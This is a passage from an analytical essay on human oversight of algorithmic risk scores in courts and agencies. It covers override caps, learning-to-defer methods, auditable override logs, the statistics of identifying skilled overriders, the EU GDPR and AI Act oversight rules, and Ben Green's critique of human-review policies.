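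Some officers Riley interviewed got round the cap by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report to the judge without recording an override, so the disagreement didn't count towards their 15% limit. A strict cap might therefore reduce recorded overrides without reducing officers' influence on judges.

### Ratings that feed the algorithm

An institution can instead ask people to rate what they observe, enter the ratings into the formula and let the formula decide. This suits people like Einhorn's pathologists, who were better at observing than at forecasting. Regression also accounts for overlap between a rating and the other facts by weighting the rating according to what it adds to the prediction. Using ratings this way requires clear rating scales, enough outcomes to fit the weights, and regular checks that the ratings still predict the outcome.

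It also needs people to rate honestly when they know how their ratings will affect the recommendation. One Virginia officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between recommendations, the officer would change the entries for employment and drug history to see whether the result changed, and sometimes kept the new entries if they seemed legitimate. In one agency, two officers disagreed on whether a defendant needed 20 or 30 hours of work a week to count as employed.

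An agency could hide the score until the officer has submitted the ratings, and have two officers independently rate a sample of cases. It would still need an exception for facts that no scale covers, such as Meehl's broken leg.

### Learning to defer

Another option is to divide the cases between the person and the algorithm. Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for methods that learn from past data which cases to leave to an algorithm and which to pass to a person. A simple version has five steps:

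1. The institution collects past cases with known outcomes in which a person decided without seeing the algorithm's forecast.
2. It fits a model that uses the recorded facts to estimate the chance that the algorithm is wrong about a case.
3. It fits a second model that estimates the chance that the person is wrong.
4. It multiplies each chance by the cost of a mistake, adds the cost of the person's time to the person's total, and gives the case to whichever has the lower total.
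5. It tests the division on new cases. Once the system is in use, it continues to give a few randomly chosen cases to the other party, so that it notices if either gets better or worse.

More elaborate versions train the forecasting algorithm and the sorting rule together, so that the algorithm can specialise in the cases it will keep.

In the earlier example, where the algorithm was better at ordinary cases and the person at unusual ones, the algorithm alone was wrong in 14% of all cases. Sending every unusual case to the person and the rest to the algorithm would reduce this to 11%. Imperfect sorting can still help. If the rule sends only 70% of the unusual cases to the person, along with 10% of the ordinary ones, the error rate is 12.8%.

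The sorting rule, however, can use only recorded facts. If a defendant will be in hospital on the day of his hearing but his file looks ordinary, the rule would assign his case to the algorithm and no judge would hear about the hospital. Defendants and their lawyers would therefore need a way to ask for a judge. The first step is also difficult in bail cases, where selective labels hide many of the judges' mistakes. Green also notes, from research on automation, that people may lose skill at a job that an algorithm mostly does.

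The calculations from the X-ray experiment support dividing cases, mainly because the radiologists combined the algorithm's forecasts badly with their own. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a similar conclusion by Dai and Singh, who recommend that an algorithm screen low-risk patients first, which avoids unnecessary treatment. For high-risk patients, they recommend using it for a second opinion after a specialist, which reduces missed diagnoses. For some patients in between, not using the algorithm at all gave the best results. A trial in a hospital that divides its cases would be stronger evidence than either set of calculations.

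### Overrides for people with a proven record

Some people override well, as a minority of the bail judges in the natural experiments did. Suppose ten officers each make 100 overrides. If nine of them each add 5 errors and the tenth removes 10, the overrides add 35 errors overall.

| Who may override | Change in errors |
|---|---|
| All ten officers | 9 × 5 − 10 = 35 more |
| Nobody | 0 |
| Only the skilled officer | 10 fewer |

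The best policy depends on finding the skilled officer, and 100 cases are too few to do that reliably. An error rate of 20% measured on 100 cases has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points. An officer whose true error rate is 20% will therefore have a measured rate below 16% or above 24% about a quarter to a third of the time.

Overrides are even harder to judge. An override reverses a yes-or-no recommendation, so it either corrects an error or adds one. To remove a net 10 errors in 100 overrides, the skilled officer has to be right in 55 of them, while the others are right in 47 or 48. That gap is only about 7.5 points, and each officer's rate has a standard error of 5 points.

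Suppose the court lets officers continue to override if their first 100 overrides corrected more errors than they added. About 27% of the nine ordinary officers, or two or three of them, will pass by luck, and the skilled officer has about an 18% chance of failing. Over their next 100 overrides each, the officers who passed would on average together add about 4 more errors than they corrected, so the court would do better to allow no overrides. If it let only the officer with the best record continue, it would choose the skilled one about half the time.

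A record of 1,000 overrides would make the test fairly reliable, because only about one ordinary officer in 20 would then pass. But an officer who handles 1,000 cases a year and overrides a tenth of them would need ten years to reach 1,000 overrides.

If the officers recorded their reasons for overrides consistently, the court could learn faster by evaluating those reasons instead of individual officers. The ten officers make 1,000 overrides in total. If 200 of these rely on a defendant's lost housing, the share that were right has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If lost housing turns out to be a good reason to override, the court could add it to the algorithm.

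### An override log that can be audited

An entry for the 24-year-old who has just lost his lodgings might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Officer's forecast before seeing the score | 50% |
| Score and recommendation | 20%, release |
| Officer's forecast after seeing the score | 43% |
| Private fact relied on, and its source | Lost his lodgings last week, according to his lawyer |
| Any aim other than preventing a missed hearing | None |
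| Decision and conditions | Jail |
| Outcome | Not observable |

An auditor who has both of the officer's forecasts can see how much she changed her forecast after seeing the score, and whether her final forecasts are more accurate than her first ones or the algorithm's. Asking for the first forecast may also improve her decisions. Green cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. The auditor can use the entry for other aims to tell a deliberate act of leniency from a forecasting mistake.

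The log should cover cases in which the officer agreed with the algorithm, or at least a random sample of them, because following a wrong recommendation is also a mistake. It should also record every change to the data behind the score. Changing a defendant's employment status to get a different recommendation has the same effect as an override, but a log of formal overrides alone would miss it. Riley classifies overrides by whether rules govern them, whether they leave a record, who can see them and whether they break an explicit rule.

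A log of overrides needs a separate category for outcomes that can't be observed. Suppose an officer makes 60 overrides to release defendants and 40 to jail them, and 45 of the 60 she releases return to court. Nobody knows how many of the 40 she jailed would have missed court, so she was right in anywhere from 45 to 85 of her 100 overrides. If the log left out the unobserved outcomes, she would appear to be right 75% of the time, but that figure would cover only her decisions to release.

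A court that assigns cases at random can narrow the range by comparing her with more lenient colleagues. Other agencies may find an outcome that is recorded whatever they decide, as the child protection trial did with hospital injuries. Where the law allows it, a court could also release a few of the people an officer would jail, chosen at random from cases close to the threshold. If it released 10 of the 40 and 3 missed court, the best guess would be that about 12 of the 40 would have missed court. She would then have been right in about 57 of her 100 overrides, although a sample of 10 gives only a rough estimate.

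### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a decision falls outside the rule only if a human reviewer is meaningfully involved, so approving whatever the algorithm recommends is not enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

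According to Green, some of the guidance treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that a decision is really automated. But the agreement rate alone can't show whether people have stopped checking, just as it couldn't for the radiologists who rejected fewer alerts over time. A log like the one above would give a regulator better evidence.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. By March 2026, a draft compromise in the Council of the EU appeared to have dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

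Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

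These duties do not apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that they were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems listed in Annex III, which include many used in hiring and education. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by Annex I, which include many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

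### Green's objection

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong, which people mostly cannot do. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms forecast better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the forecasts. None of the policies required agencies to test beforehand whether their staff could do this.

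Green also argues that such rules do harm by making poor algorithms seem safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use the COMPAS risk tool in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because he would have received the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning contradictory because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

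He proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify its use in writing, show by experiment that staff can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body. The algorithm could decide most or all cases if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. People would decide alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In all other cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could add the algorithm only if research showed that it helped them.

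The evidence on overrides in probation, hiring and bail mostly supports Green's view that people oversee algorithms poorly. But the Allegheny hotline workers seem to have caught at least some wrong scores, and two child protection trials that came after Green's paper had encouraging results. His demand that oversight be tested in advance is therefore easier to defend than a general presumption that it fails.

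Human review can also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as accountability. A judge can explain a decision in public, and a higher court can reverse it. But Green argues that in practice oversight rules often shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the staff who use it. Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed poor detective work. Yet the department had chosen a system that he admitted was wrong 96% of the time. A named reviewer improves accountability only if the people who bought the algorithm and set its threshold also have to answer for their choices.

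Another purpose is contestability, which is people's ability to challenge decisions about themselves. Checking a challenge is easier for a reviewer than spotting errors unaided. If a defendant says that the file contains someone else's conviction, the defendant has identified the possible mistake and the reviewer only has to check it. Green objects that many people don't know they can appeal, and that an appeal may come too late to prevent harm. An agency could reduce both problems by showing people the recorded facts before it decides.

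The strongest case for human judgement is that it can weigh aims the score omits. Accuracy figures don't measure whether Virginia's judges were right to be lenient towards young people with high scores. Green accepts that some decisions require this kind of judgement, but he cites experiments in which judges, law students and lay people gave risk more weight relative to other aims after seeing a risk score. He would have the agency either build the missing aims into the algorithm or stop using it. A legislature could write a fixed allowance for youth into a formula, but specifying in advance how much mercy a particular defendant deserves would be much harder.
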